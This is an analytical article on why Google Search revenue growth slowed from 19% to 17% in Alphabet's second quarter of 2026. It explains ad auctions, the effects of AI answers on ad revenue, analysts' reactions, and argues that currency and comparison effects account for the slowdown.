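# Google Search revenue growth in Alphabet's second quarter of 2026: why it slowed and whether AI answers affect advertising

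## How Google earns money from searches and reports it

Google Search is free to use and earns money from advertisements on its results pages. Google belongs to Alphabet, a listed American company that publishes its accounts every quarter. Search advertising is Alphabet's largest source of revenue, and the company reports it under Google Search & other. That line brought in $224.5 billion of Alphabet's $402.8 billion in revenue in 2025, according to *Management's Discussion and Analysis of Financial Condition and Results of Operations* in its annual report.

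Since 2024, Google has been adding AI-written answers to its search pages. A good answer may give users less reason to click on ads, but it may also lead them to do more searches, some of which show ads. Investors and advertisers took new interest in these effects in July 2026, when Alphabet reported that Search revenue growth had slowed to 17%, from 19% the quarter before. Growth had previously risen for four quarters. A change of two percentage points can have many causes, and telling them apart requires knowing how Google earns money from searches and what Alphabet counts as Search revenue.

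### From a query to a paid click

Google's *The ad auction*, a help page for advertisers, explains how Google chooses ads for a search such as "pizza delivery". Google first collects the ads whose keywords (the words and phrases an advertiser has chosen to compete for) match the query closely enough. It drops ads that cannot run, for instance because they target another country, and then ads that miss a minimum standard of quality. It orders the rest by a score called Ad Rank, which combines the advertiser's bid, the quality of the ad and the page it links to, the context of the search, and the expected effect of extras such as a phone number. Google runs a separate auction for each ad location on the page and repeats the process for every search.

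Advertisers normally pay no more than their bid, and often much less. According to Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, an advertiser pays the minimum needed to clear the thresholds and beat the Ad Rank of the competitor immediately below. Suppose Ad Rank were simply the bid times a quality score out of ten. Pizzeria A bids $4 with a quality of 4, which makes 16. Pizzeria B bids $3 with a quality of 8, which makes 24, and C bids $2 with a quality of 6, which makes 12. B comes first and needs only $2.00 to match A's 16. A comes second and needs $3.00 to match C's 12. C has nobody below it and pays a reserve price. B ranks above A and pays less per click because its ad has a higher quality score. The real Ad Rank includes more factors, and an advertiser far ahead of the next one may pay extra for the greater certainty of winning.

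If Jose clicks on B's ad, B owes Google $2.00. A click that the advertiser pays for is called a paid click. If Jose looks at the ads but clicks on none, Google earns nothing from the search, as Google explains in its guide to how it makes money.

Google also sets the rules of its ad auctions, so a rise in click prices may not mean that demand from advertisers has grown. In its remedies ruling in the antitrust case against Google, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) ordered the company to disclose material changes to its ad auctions, partly to stop it from raising prices by secretly adjusting them.

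*How Google Search ads work* (Kantak, 2020), by a Google vice president for ads products, reported that 80% of searches, averaged over four years, had no ads at the top of the results. Fewer than 5% had four text ads there. Nearly all ads appeared on searches with a commercial purpose, such as "sneakers" or "plumber". These figures are old and leave out ads lower on the page, though Google still describes the large majority of searches as free of ads in its guide. The share of searches with ads also changes with the economy. In April 2020, when advertisers were cutting budgets and users were shopping less, people saw on average 40% fewer top text ads per search than a year before.

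An AI answer to a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthday therefore costs Google almost no advertising revenue. That revenue depends on the minority of searches that are commercial.

### Two ways to split the revenue

Cost per click is the average amount an advertiser pays for a paid click. It gives the first of two identities, which are true by definition and useful for that reason:

revenue = paid clicks × cost per click

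revenue = queries × revenue per query

People in the industry call the advertising revenue from a set of searches "monetization" and usually state it per query, as in the second line. Alphabet calculates cost per click from click-driven revenue only, so the identity in the first line is exact for that revenue and approximate for the whole revenue line if Google earns some of it in other ways.

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 searches, ads appear on 200. Users click those ads 30 times, and advertisers pay an average of $2.00 per click. Google's revenue is $60, or 6 cents per search.

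Growth rates combine by multiplication:

1 + revenue growth = (1 + click growth) × (1 + price growth)

If clicks rise 10%, from 30 to 33, and the price per click rises 20%, from $2.00 to $2.40, revenue rises 32% to $79.20, because 1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32. Adding the two rates would give 30%, which leaves out the higher price on the extra clicks. If clicks instead fall 10%, to 27, and the price rises 20%, revenue still grows 8%, so revenue can grow even when people click on fewer ads. Alphabet's figures for 2025 fit this rule. Clicks rose 6% and the price per click rose 7%, which together give 13.4%, the rate at which the revenue line grew.

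The second identity also gives the change in revenue per query when growth in revenue and queries is known. If revenue grows 8% while queries grow 20%, revenue per query changes by a factor of 1.08 ÷ 1.20, or 0.90, which is a fall of 10%.

### What Search & other contains

Alphabet divides Google's advertising revenue into three lines.

| Line | Where the ads appear | 2024, $ billion | 2025, $ billion | Change |
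|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | Google's search pages, Gmail, Google Maps, Google Play | 198.1 | 224.5 | +13% |
| YouTube ads | YouTube | 36.1 | 40.4 | +12% |
| Google Network | Other companies' sites and apps | 30.4 | 29.8 | −2% |

From here on, "search revenue" means the first line, Search & other. It includes revenue from searches made through browsers that use Google as their default. Alphabet pays browser makers and phone companies for that traffic, but it books the payments as a cost, so they do not reduce the revenue shown. The Network line covers ads that Google places for other publishers through services such as AdSense and AdMob, and most of the money goes to those publishers. Alphabet tracks Network ads by impressions (the number of times an ad appears) and uses paid clicks and cost per click only for Search & other.

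The "other" in the name makes it harder to tell how ads on the results page are doing. A good quarter for ads in Google Maps raises the total even if nothing has changed on the results page, and the accounts do not separate the two. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google's chief business officer, Philipp Schindler, reviewed Search and included better-matched ads in Maps and Discover (Google's feed of suggested articles).

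### How to read a growth rate

Year-over-year growth is the percentage change from the same quarter a year earlier. This comparison removes seasonal swings in advertising. A business that takes in $100 million in spring, $130 million at Christmas and $112 million the next spring has grown 12% year over year, although its revenue has fallen by $18 million since Christmas.

Constant-currency growth is growth recalculated as if exchange rates had not changed since the year before. For example, a company sells $50 million in the United States and €50 million in Europe when a euro is worth one dollar, for a total of $100 million. A year later, sales in each region have grown 10% in local currency and the euro has risen to $1.10. The company reports $55 million plus $60.5 million, an increase of 15.5%, but its constant-currency growth is 10%. The difference of 5.5 percentage points is the currency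 effect, called a tailwind when positive and a headwind when negative. This effect usually matters for Alphabet because customers outside the United States supplied about half of its revenue in 2025. In the first quarter of 2026, Alphabet reported growth of 22% for the whole company, or 19% in constant currency. The chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that Google Services, the segment that contains Search, had a strong tailwind, but she gave no number.

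The comparison effect arises because growth is measured against an earlier quarter. Revenue that goes from 100 to 110 to 121 over three years grows 10% each time. If the middle year is unusually strong, at 115, growth is 15% and then about 5%. The second figure looks like a slump, even though revenue still ends at 121. A weak middle year makes the next year's growth look stronger.

### AI Overviews, AI Mode and AI Max

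AI Overviews are AI-written summaries at the top of the ordinary results page, with links to web pages. *Generative AI in Search*, by Google's head of Search (Reid, 2024), announced their release to everyone in the United States on 14 May 2024. Ads continued to appear in labelled slots on the page. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia noted that Google does not show a summary for every query, but Google has steadily shown more of them. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) gave two outside estimates for July 2026: the measurement company Similarweb put the share at 43% of queries, and its competitor Semrush put it at 48%. The share is higher for informational queries, which are the least likely to carry ads, so the share of revenue exposed to AI Overviews is probably smaller than either percentage suggests.

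AI Mode is Google's conversational search. Google's *A closer look inside AI Mode* describes how a user asks a question, often a long one, and gets a full answer with links and a search bar at the bottom for follow-up questions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that testing began in March 2025 with subscribers to a paid plan. Google opened AI Mode to American users that May, when Reid (2025) presented new AI features in *AI in Search*, and expanded it globally in October. In July 2026, Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that AI Mode had more than 1 billion monthly users. By then, Google had joined AI Overviews and AI Mode into a single search experience, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

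*Google AI Mode hits 1 billion users* (PPC Land, 2026) summarizes Google's usage data, which show that AI Mode queries have more than doubled every quarter and are three times as long as traditional queries. Neither figure shows AI Mode's share of all searches, which could still be small despite this growth.

Text ads reached AI Mode in late 2025. By mid-2026 the search-data company SE Ranking found them on 29.45% of the American commercial queries it sampled, according to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Mode ads reach nearly 30% of queries*. The study left out product carousels, and SE Ranking thought the true rate might be higher because AI Mode's results vary. The sample held only commercial queries, so the figure isn't comparable with Kantak's, which covers all searches. In April 2026 Google was also testing a format that lists retailers selling the products AI Mode recommends, and running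 a pilot named Direct Offers with brands such as Gap and L'Oréal.

AI Max is a setting that advertisers can turn on to let Google's AI match their search ads to queries beyond their chosen keywords and adapt the ads' text. Google introduced it in 2025 and took it out of beta in April 2026. The setting affects the first step of the auction. Someone who asks AI Mode how to feed nine children after a football match may never type "pizza delivery", so a pizzeria that relies on that keyword may miss the auction. If AI Max lets more ads in, more searches can carry an ad and more advertisers compete for each place.

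These products can change revenue per query in two ways that are hard to tell apart from outside Google. In the earlier hypothetical example, 1,000 searches earn $60. An AI feature might prompt 100 incremental queries, which are questions nobody would otherwise have asked Google. If none of them carries an ad, revenue stays at $60 and revenue per query falls from 6 cents to about 5.5. In this case, called dilution, the average drops because the added queries earn little, and Google loses no existing revenue.

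If there are no extra questions, but 50 of the 200 searches with ads move to an AI page that earns half as much from each, Google loses 15 cents on each of the 50, because a search with ads used to earn 30 cents on average. The total loss is $7.50, and revenue per query falls to 5.25 cents. This is displacement, the move of a search from a page that earns more advertising revenue to one that earns less. An outsider who knew only that revenue per query had fallen by about a tenth could not tell whether extra questions or displacement had caused it. In practice, both may happen at once.

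### What Alphabet does not publish

Alphabet reports revenue for each business line in dollars, but it gives only percentage changes for paid clicks and cost per click, so the number of clicks and the average price are unknown. It says it updates its counting methods from time to time. It doesn't publish the number of queries, so revenue per query is also unknown. Nor does it report revenue for AI Overviews, AI Mode or AI Max, or by advertiser industry.

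On Alphabet's April 2026 call, Pichai said queries were at an all-time high and Schindler named retail and finance as the main sources of growth, but neither gave figures to support this. In its annual report, Alphabet attributes the 2025 growth to more queries, more spending by advertisers and better ad formats, but does not compare their contributions.

Reid testified in the 2025 remedies hearing that Google searches in the United States had increased by 1.5% to 2% since the introduction of AI Overviews. That is modest beside revenue growth of 13%, and the figure predates the general release of AI Mode. For AI Mode, there is only a caution in the annual report, where Alphabet tells investors that it may earn money from AI Overviews and AI Mode differently than from its older services. Alphabet adds that this could affect revenue growth, without saying in which direction.

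## What Alphabet reported in July 2026 and how it was read

Alphabet published its second-quarter results on 22 July 2026, after the American stock market closed. Search revenue for the three months to 30 June was $63.27 billion, up 17% from $54.19 billion a year earlier. Growth in the first quarter had been 19%. Google's executives presented the second-quarter result as strong, and most analysts agreed. Hardly anyone asked why growth had slowed, and the company didn't explain it.

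### The second-quarter figures

Advertising brought in $81.6 billion of Alphabet's $119.8 billion in revenue. PPC Land gave exact amounts for the three advertising lines, which add up as follows:

| Line | Q2 2025, $ billion | Q2 2026, $ billion | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Search & other | 54.19 | 63.27 | +17% |
| YouTube ads | 9.80 | 11.06 | +13% |
| Google Network | 7.35 | 7.30 | −1% |
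| All Google advertising | 71.34 | 81.63 | +14% |

Search produced $9.1 billion of the $10.3 billion increase in Google's ad revenue. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ad Revenue Up 14.5% With Revenue Up 24%* (2026) mistakenly called the $81.6 billion total "search ad revenues" in its opening sentence, implying that Search grew 14.5%, but gave the correct 17% in the next paragraph.

Of the three advertising lines, only Search did worse than in the first quarter. Alphabet (2026) reported in April that YouTube ad revenue had grown 11% in that quarter, and Network revenue had fallen 4% from a year earlier, according to PPC Land. If advertisers had been cutting their budgets everywhere, YouTube and Network would probably have weakened too. This is only weak evidence against a general cut, because the football World Cup began on 11 June. Ashkenazi said the tournament had lifted advertising, particularly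 on YouTube, and PPC Land raised the possibility that it had also helped Network.

Search Engine Journal's *Google Search Revenue Growth Eases After A Year Of Acceleration* gives the growth rates up to the July report. The last column below is calculated from the other two, and it is approximate for 2025 because the growth rates are rounded.

| Quarter | Search revenue, $ billion | Year-over-year growth | Added in a year, $ billion |
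|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 50.7 | 10% | about 5 |
| Q2 2025 | 54.2 | 12% | about 6 |
| Q3 2025 | 56.6 | 15% | about 7 |
| Q4 2025 | 63.1 | 17% | about 9 |
| Q1 2026 | 60.4 | 19% | 9.7 |
| Q2 2026 | 63.3 | 17% | 9.1 |

Calculated from the revenue figures, Search growth fell from about 19.1% in the first quarter to 16.8% in the second, a drop of about 2.3 percentage points, which is slightly larger than the rounded rates suggest. If growth had stayed at 19.1%, Search would have brought in roughly $1.3 billion more, or 2% of its revenue for the quarter. Any explanation of the slowdown has to account for that amount, which is small enough that several ordinary causes could produce it.

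Year-over-year growth slowed because revenue rose 4.8% from the first quarter to the second in 2026, compared with 6.9% between the same quarters of 2025. These figures don't show whether the second quarter of 2026 was weak or the second quarter of 2025 was unusually strong.

Analysts had forecast almost exactly this result. StreetAccount, a service that collects their estimates, put the average for Search revenue at $63.4 billion, Search Engine Roundtable reported. That would have been growth of 17.0% from $54.19 billion a year earlier. Analysts therefore already expected the slowdown, and actual revenue missed their average by only about 0.2%. The average doesn't show why they expected slower growth, and their reasons may have differed, but the close forecast helps explain why so few of them remarked on the slowdown afterwards.

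Alphabet's overall growth also drew attention away from Search. Total revenue grew 24%, up from 22% in the first quarter. In constant currency, growth accelerated more sharply, from 19% to 23%. Most of the acceleration came from Google Cloud, which rents out computing power and AI models. Cloud revenue rose 82% to $24.8 billion, about $11.2 billion more than a year earlier, while Search revenue rose by $9.1 billion. In the first quarter, Search had added more than Cloud, about $9.7 billion compared with $7.7 billion.

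### What Google's executives said on the call

In the results release, Alphabet (2026) quoted Pichai as saying that AI features were "driving Search query growth". On the conference call with analysts that followed, Pichai, Schindler and Ashkenazi all said that Search revenue had grown 17%, and none mentioned the previous quarter's 19%.

Schindler told analysts that retail and finance had contributed most to Search growth, and Ashkenazi repeated this. Schindler also described another reason for growth, Google's use of its Gemini models throughout its advertising systems to choose more relevant ads for long queries and to run tools such as AI Max.

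Ashkenazi came closest to discussing a slowdown in her comments on the third quarter. She said Search growth would be measured against a stronger period a year earlier, and exchange rates would go from slightly helping revenue to slightly hurting it. She did not apply either point to the second quarter.

Nine analysts asked questions on Alphabet's call. Ron Josey of Citi, the seventh, was the only one to ask about advertising revenue from searches. He asked how advertisers were using the extra information that AI searches give Google about what people want. He also said that a company of Google's size was "still growing 17%" and asked what was behind the record number of searches. He treated 17% as surprisingly high, and none of the analysts asked why growth wasn't 19%.

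Schindler similarly credited many parts of the business working well together and "very, very deep Gemini integration". He said all the major industries had contributed, led by retail, followed by finance, technology, media and entertainment.

The other analysts mostly asked about AI models, the cost of computing capacity, and TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs and has begun to sell. *Alphabet Smashes Ad Revenue Earnings Again*, an article in the advertising technology trade publication AdExchanger, counted 28 mentions of TPUs on the call and 21 of "advertiser", "advertisers" and "advertising" combined. It also reported that investors never raised advertising in the question period. That overlooks Josey's question and one from the last analyst, who asked what could speed up revenue growth at YouTube. Still, two questions in a session that long is very few for a company that gets two-thirds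 of its revenue from ads.

### Search Engine Journal's account

Search Engine Journal is a trade publication for people who work on how websites appear in search engines. Its senior news writer, Matt G. Southern, made the slowdown the main subject of his report on the results. He gave the growth rate for each quarter since the start of 2025 and noted that growth slowed in the second quarter of 2026 after accelerating for four quarters, though revenue was still rising.

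Southern cited Google's own statements for the causes. He reported what Pichai said about queries and what Schindler said about Gemini and the industries that had spent more. He added that Google had not disclosed how much any industry contributed. He also reported Schindler's claim that AI Max was helping advertisers reach searches that had been hard to earn money from, but noted that Google had not disclosed how much revenue AI Max had brought in.

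All of this explains why Search revenue grew but not why its growth slowed, and Southern did not offer a cause for the slowdown. Google had been putting Gemini into its ad systems for some time, and AI Max left beta in April, at the start of the quarter in which growth slowed. If AI Max contributed more to growth in the second quarter than in the first, the contribution from everything else must have fallen by more than overall growth did. Southern came close to this point when he noted that Google had credited AI through a year of acceleration and continued to do so after growth slowed.

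Southern is less convincing on which industries drove the growth. He contrasted Google's longer list for the second quarter, which included technology, media and entertainment, with its first-quarter list, which named retail and finance as the main drivers and health as another contributor. The lists are poor evidence of the shift between industries that this contrast suggests. In their prepared remarks in July, Schindler and Ashkenazi named retail and finance, as Schindler had in April. Schindler gave the longer list only in his reply to Josey, when he was saying that growth was broad.

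They are no better as a guide to the slowdown. Suppose retailers had added $4 billion to Search revenue over a year in the first quarter and $3 billion in the second. Retail could still have been the largest contributor both times, and Schindler could truthfully have put it first both times, even though it would account for most of the slowdown. Without amounts, an ordering of industries cannot rule this out. (The dollar figures here are invented.)

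Southern also warned his readers, many of whom run websites, not to judge their own traffic by Google's revenue. Google can earn more from ads while sending a given site fewer visitors. He noted that a new report in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners, counts how often a site appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode but leaves out clicks.

The article ends with the question of whether the second quarter was a temporary dip or the start of a period of slower growth. Southern wrote that forecasts that assume continued acceleration may need another look if the first quarter turns out to have been the peak. StreetAccount's average suggests that analysts were not assuming continued acceleration, at least for the second quarter.

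### Why the shares fell

Alphabet's shares fell about 7% the day after the results. Most of the evidence suggests that the cause was spending rather than slower Search growth.

Alphabet's shares at first rose $2.71 to $344.62 in after-hours trading, according to Ortutay's *Google's Q2 earnings of $112.11B beat Wall Street's expectations on AI boom* (2026). The Associated Press filed that story shortly after 5 p.m. in New York, about an hour after the Search figure became public. Later that evening the shares were down more than 2%, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). On Thursday they were at $317.36, down 7.18%, when Benzinga published *Alphabet AI Bill Steals Spotlight From Blockbuster Q2 Earnings*.

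In between, Ashkenazi had raised the 2026 forecast for capital expenditure on the call, from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion. For Alphabet, capital expenditure mostly means servers and data centers. According to INDmoney, a brokerage, the shares barely moved on the revenue and profit figures, then dropped sharply within minutes of the new forecast.

That timing is suggestive, but it doesn't clearly show whether traders were reacting to spending or to Search. Ashkenazi warned about Search comparisons and exchange rates shortly before she discussed capital expenditure, so traders who sold within minutes of her spending remarks had also just heard the Search warning.

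The commentary is more one-sided. Axios' *What worried investors about Alphabet* said there was no clear answer and offered a few guesses, none of which was Search. One was the spending forecast, which analysts had expected to be about $187 billion. Another was the operating margin, which at 34% was higher than a year earlier but lower than in the first quarter. Axios also pointed to free cash flow, the money left after capital expenditure, which was minus $5.9 billion, the first negative figure since Google went public in 2004. In *How Alphabet Is Building an End-to-End AI Business* (2026), from the investment research firm Morningstar, chief US market strategist Dave Sekera thought capital expenditure was the reason and mentioned Search as one of the good parts of the report.

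SiliconANGLE also noted that, excluding investment gains, Alphabet earned $2.85 per share, slightly below the $2.89 analysts had forecast. There were enough other reasons for the share price to fall, so we can infer little from it about how investors viewed Search growth slowing from 19% to 17%.

### What analysts wrote about Search

Before the results came out, analysts were focused on Cloud rather than Search. On the day of the announcement, Otto (2026) wrote in S&P Global's *Alphabet earnings preview* that the stock's performance would probably depend on Cloud if Search and advertising stayed resilient. Her main question was whether Cloud's profit margin had peaked.

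Five days later her colleague Kataria (2026), in *Alphabet postQ*, also described Search as "resilient", and concentrated on cash flow and on Cloud, which accounted for nearly all of the revenue surprise. Alphabet's revenue was about $2.6 billion (2.2%) above the average forecast in S&P's data, and Cloud revenue was about $2.3 billion (10%) above its own forecast. Analysts then raised their revenue forecasts for the third quarter and the full year, mostly because they expected more from Cloud.

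The banks and brokers wrote about much the same things. Benzinga summarized notes from five firms, and Newsquawk's *Sell-side on Alphabet (GOOGL) post-earnings* summarized notes from seven others. Nearly all twelve firms discussed spending on AI. Guggenheim expected capital expenditure of almost $350 billion in 2027, compared with a general forecast of $265 billion. Barclays called the rise in spending an "explosion". In the summaries, only JPMorgan, Citi and Rosenblatt mentioned Search by name, and none of the firms mentioned that its growth had slowed. The full notes are longer and may have discussed the slowdown.

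Three of the firms lowered their price targets, which are estimates of a share's future value. Morgan Stanley cut its target from $415 to $400 because it expected investment to outweigh revenue and reduce earnings per share. Oppenheimer went from $445 to $400, citing lower margins in Google Services and higher financing costs. Wells Fargo went from $418 to $411, citing spending, Cloud margins and tougher comparisons for Google Services in the second half of the year. The last of these was the only reason any of the three gave that related to Search growth.

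A few others also wrote about a slowdown to come. Rosenblatt's analyst, Crockett, called Search stable but noted that Google had signaled slightly softer advertising trends for the next quarter. Kataria relayed Ashkenazi's warnings about comparisons and exchange rates, and PPC Land explained that these would make growth harder to achieve in the third quarter, whatever happened to underlying demand. (PPC Land also ran a subheading saying that Search advertising "accelerates", although the paragraph below it correctly put growth at 17%, down from 19% earlier.) None of them applied the same reasoning to the slowdown that had just happened.

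Several analysts took the 17% growth as a sign that AI was good for Google's search business. JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth cited it, along with Cloud growth, as evidence that Alphabet's AI spending was producing returns. Morningstar's *Alphabet earnings* reported "continued strength in Search" and described the adoption of AI Mode as encouraging. Nate Elliott, an analyst at the research firm Emarketer, told Ortutay that continued strong growth in search advertising supported Google's claim that AI adds to search and does not replace it.

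Elliott's inference is partly right. If AI chatbots had already taken a large share of the searches that earn money, 17% growth would be very hard to explain. But growth alone cannot show that AI adds revenue, because that depends on what Search would have earned without it. AI answers added five percentage points to growth if Search would otherwise have grown 12%, but took away three if it would have grown 20%. The inference also doesn't explain why growth changed from one quarter to the next, since the same argument would have worked equally well at 19% or 15%.

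### The Motley Fool's explanation

Only one of these commentators, Daniel Sparks, tried to explain the slowdown itself. In The Motley Fool's *Google Search Revenue Grew 17% Last Quarter, Down From 19%*, he complained that, judging by the headlines, almost nobody had noticed it. He thought the Search figure mattered more than the spending forecast or the paper gains on investments, because investors were asking how much of Google's core business AI chatbots might take. People who expected the chatbots to win had been waiting for slower growth like this. The Motley Fool sells investment advice to the public, and it owned and recommended Alphabet's shares.

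He then argued that it did not support them. In the first quarter of 2026, Search was growing on top of a 10% rise the year before. In the second it was growing on top of 12%. Compounding the two years gives:

first quarter: 1.10 × 1.19 = 1.31

second quarter: 1.12 × 1.17 = 1.31

Search had grown by about 31% over two years in both cases, so on that measure it had not slowed. Sparks concluded that the lower rate seemed to reflect a tougher comparison more than a change in demand.

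The calculation is sound, but the growth rates are rounded, so the two results could differ by about a percentage point in either direction, which is a fair part of the 2.3 points to be explained. The two-year figure also averages a year of faster growth with a year of slower growth, so it would look steady even if demand had weakened in the past few months after an unusually good spring in 2025. Sparks showed that the slowdown need not mean weaker demand, but did not show that demand had held up.

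He based this on Pichai's statement that AI features were increasing the number of queries. He would expect the opposite if people were leaving for AI assistants. The statement is better evidence of whether people still use Google than of how revenue will change, because most searches carry no ads and Google did not say which kinds of queries had increased.

Sparks wrote that the case against Google is about the next several years, and that one slower quarter could neither prove nor refute it. He advised his readers to keep the stock, watch the two-year figure, and treat a fall below 31% as an early warning. Search revenue rose 15% in the third quarter of 2025, so it would need to grow about 14% in the third quarter of 2026 to keep the two-year figure at 31% (1.31 ÷ 1.15 ≈ 1.14). Year-over-year growth could therefore fall another three percentage points without setting off his warning.

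## The view that currency and timing explain the slowdown

The Motley Fool's Daniel Sparks attributed the slowdown to a stronger quarter a year earlier. Exchange rates are a more convincing explanation. Currency movements added about three percentage points to Alphabet's revenue growth in the first quarter of 2026 and about one in the second. Search growth fell from 19% to 17% at the same time, so the two-point drop may reflect currency rather than any change in searches or ads.

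Alphabet had forecast this change in April, when Ashkenazi said the tailwind would shrink from three points to about one, according to Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Transcript* (2026). S&P Global's *Alphabet postQ snapshot* (2026) repeated the forecast in May, which may help explain why analysts' average estimate for Search came so close to 17%. When JPMorgan's Doug Anmuth asked Schindler on the April call what was behind the record number of searches, Schindler first pointed out that exchange rates had helped Google Services, and called this "important to keep in mind".

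### How far the tailwind shrank

The growth rates are rounded, so the gaps of three points and one point are too imprecise to settle the matter. Growth of 22% can mean anything from 21.5% to 22.5%, and 19% is rounded the same way, so the first-quarter gap could be anywhere from two to four points. The second-quarter gap, between 24% and 23%, could be anywhere from zero to two. The currency tailwind might therefore have shrunk by as much as four points or not at all.

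The dollar amounts are much more exact. In April, Alphabet (2026) reported a currency effect of $3,005 million for the first quarter, and in July it reported $740 million for the second.

| | Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue a year earlier, $ million | 89,974 | 96,540 |
| Revenue, $ million | 110,076 | 119,690 |
| Currency effect, $ million | 3,005 | 740 |
| Reported growth | 22.34% | 23.98% |
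| Constant-currency growth | 19.00% | 23.21% |
| Currency effect, percentage points | 3.34 | 0.77 |

The tailwind therefore shrank by 2.57 points, and rounding can change that by less than a hundredth of a point. Search growth fell by 2.37 points. (The revenue in the table leaves out gains and losses on hedges, the contracts Alphabet uses to offset part of its currency risk. Alphabet books those for the company as a whole, so they do not cushion the Search figures.)

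About three-quarters of this swing comes from the dollar's fall in 2025, a year before Search growth slowed. Exchange rates reduced Alphabet's revenue by about 0.5% between the first and second quarters of 2026. Combined with the year-over-year effects, that implies that they raised revenue by about 1.6% between the same two quarters of 2025, when the dollar weakened. The first quarter of 2026 was therefore compared with a quarter before the dollar's fall, and the second with a quarter after the fall had begun.

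### An estimate for Search alone

Alphabet reports constant-currency growth for the whole company and for four regions, but not for Search. Any constant-currency figure for Search is an estimate that depends on how much of the currency effect one assigns to Search.

The simplest assumption is that currency affected every dollar of revenue equally. Search supplied 55% of revenue in the first quarter, so its share of the $3,005 million currency gain would be 55%, or about $1,650 million. That would account for 3.3 points of Search's growth in the first quarter, and the same calculation gives 0.7 points for the second. In constant currency, Search would then have grown 15.9% in the first quarter and 16.0% in the second, so its growth would not have slowed.

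Ashkenazi's outlook in July suggests that Search is more exposed than this. She said the headwind she expected in the third quarter would appear "primarily in Search and YouTube ads", according to Alphabet's call transcript (2026). If the earlier effects fell entirely on advertising, in proportion to revenue, Search growth would have risen from 14.5% to 15.7%. This assumption probably overstates the effect on advertising, because customers abroad also pay for subscriptions and cloud services in their own currencies.

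| Assumed exposure of Search | Constant-currency growth, Q1 2026 | Q2 2026 | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the company average | 17.5% | 16.4% | −1.1 |
| Company average | 15.9% | 16.0% | +0.2 |
| All currency effects fall on advertising | 14.5% | 15.7% | +1.2 |

The first row shows that much of the slowdown would remain after adjustment only if Search earned a far smaller share of its revenue abroad than the rest of Alphabet. Ashkenazi's remark suggests the opposite.

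The margin for error is fairly small, though. Outside the United States, the currency effect fell from 6.5% of year-earlier revenue to 1.5%. For that drop to explain the whole slowdown, about 47% of Search revenue would have to come from abroad, assuming Search has the same regional mix as Alphabet's other foreign revenue. For Alphabet as a whole, the share a year earlier was 51% to 52%. The currency effect fell by 6.9 points in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, which Alphabet reports as one region, but by only 3.0 points in Asia-Pacific, where it went from slightly raising growth to reducing it. The more of its foreign revenue Search earns in Europe, the more of the slowdown currency explains, but Alphabet's releases do not split Search revenue by region.

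Constant-currency figures also assume that advertisers would have spent the same amount in local currency at the old exchange rates, but exchange rates can change how much they spend. When the dollar falls, for example, a Japanese carmaker earns fewer yen from each American sale and may cut its advertising in the United States. Google would then lose dollar revenue, and Alphabet's calculation would not count that loss as a currency effect.

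### Growth over six quarters

Three points was an unusually large tailwind. Currency had added roughly one point in the second quarter of 2025, according to the July results from Alphabet (2025). It added about one again in the third, in the October results from Alphabet (2025), and in the fourth, in the February results from Alphabet (2026). In the first quarter of 2025 it had reduced growth by two points. Subtracting the company-wide effect from Search growth gives a rough constant-currency series:

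| Quarter | Search growth as reported | Currency effect on Alphabet, points | Search growth less currency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 10% | −2.0 | about 12% |
| Q2 2025 | 12% | +0.6 | about 11% |
| Q3 2025 | 15% | about +1 | about 14% |
| Q4 2025 | 17% | about +1 | about 16% |
| Q1 2026 | 19% | +3.3 | about 16% |
| Q2 2026 | 17% | +0.8 | about 16% |

The estimates for the third and fourth quarters of 2025 use rounded percentages and could be off by more than a point. Still, growth picked up in the second half of 2025 and then stayed at about 16% for three quarters, which is quite different from the year of acceleration that Search Engine Journal described. Currency contributed as much to the rise to 19% as it did to the fall back to 17%.

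In July, Ashkenazi said that the acceleration in Search had begun in the third quarter of 2025, although reported growth had already risen in the second quarter. Her date fits the last column better than the first.

If these estimates are about right, Search was growing no faster in early 2026 than at the end of 2025. That would weaken both the claim that the 19% growth showed AI speeding Search up and the claim that the 17% growth showed AI beginning to hurt it.

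### Revenue inside and outside the United States

Exchange rates don't directly affect Alphabet's American revenue, so that revenue can be used to test the currency explanation without guessing how exposed Search is to exchange rates. It grew 23% in the first quarter and 32% in the second. Much of the increase came from Cloud, which has to be subtracted before the figures can be used to assess advertising.

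Alphabet's American revenue was $10.0 billion higher than a year earlier in the first quarter and $14.8 billion higher in the second, so the yearly gain grew by $4.8 billion. Cloud's yearly gain grew by $3.4 billion worldwide. Even if all of that increase came from the United States, the yearly gain from Alphabet's other businesses there must have grown by at least $1.4 billion. (This assumes that Cloud's yearly gain did not shrink abroad, which would be surprising in a quarter when Cloud grew 82%.) Almost all of those businesses belong to Google Services, which consists mainly of advertising and subscriptions.

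Combined revenue growth for these businesses sped up in the United States, where exchange rates could not have affected the figures and where Google first released AI Overviews and AI Mode. This is what one would expect if currency caused the slowdown. It does not prove that currency slowed Search, because Search's American revenue growth could have slowed while YouTube and subscriptions did well.

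The figures for the rest of the world are harder to interpret because they include Cloud. Reported growth there fell from 21.9% to 16.6%, while constant-currency growth barely moved, from 15.4% to 15.1%, so currency explains nearly all of the combined slowdown. But if Cloud also sped up abroad, something else there, possibly Search, must have slowed even after adjusting for exchange rates.

### Whether the comparison got harder

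Revenue figures make Sparks's two-year growth rates of about 31% more precise. Search took in $48,509 million in the second quarter of 2024, according to The Fifth Person's *Alphabet Q2 2025 earnings call*, and $63,271 million two years later, an increase of 30.4%. First-quarter growth of 10% in 2025 and 19.13% in 2026 compounds to 31.0%, or between 30.4% and 31.6% because the 10% is rounded. Two-year growth therefore fell by about 0.6 points from the first quarter to the second, and by no more than 1.2.

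If two-year growth had stayed at 31.0%, Search would have grown 17.3% in the second quarter of 2026. That is 1.8 points less than in the first quarter, so the harder comparison seems to account for most of the 2.4-point slowdown. Currency alone seems to account for all of it. Together, the two effects would add up to nearly twice the slowdown.

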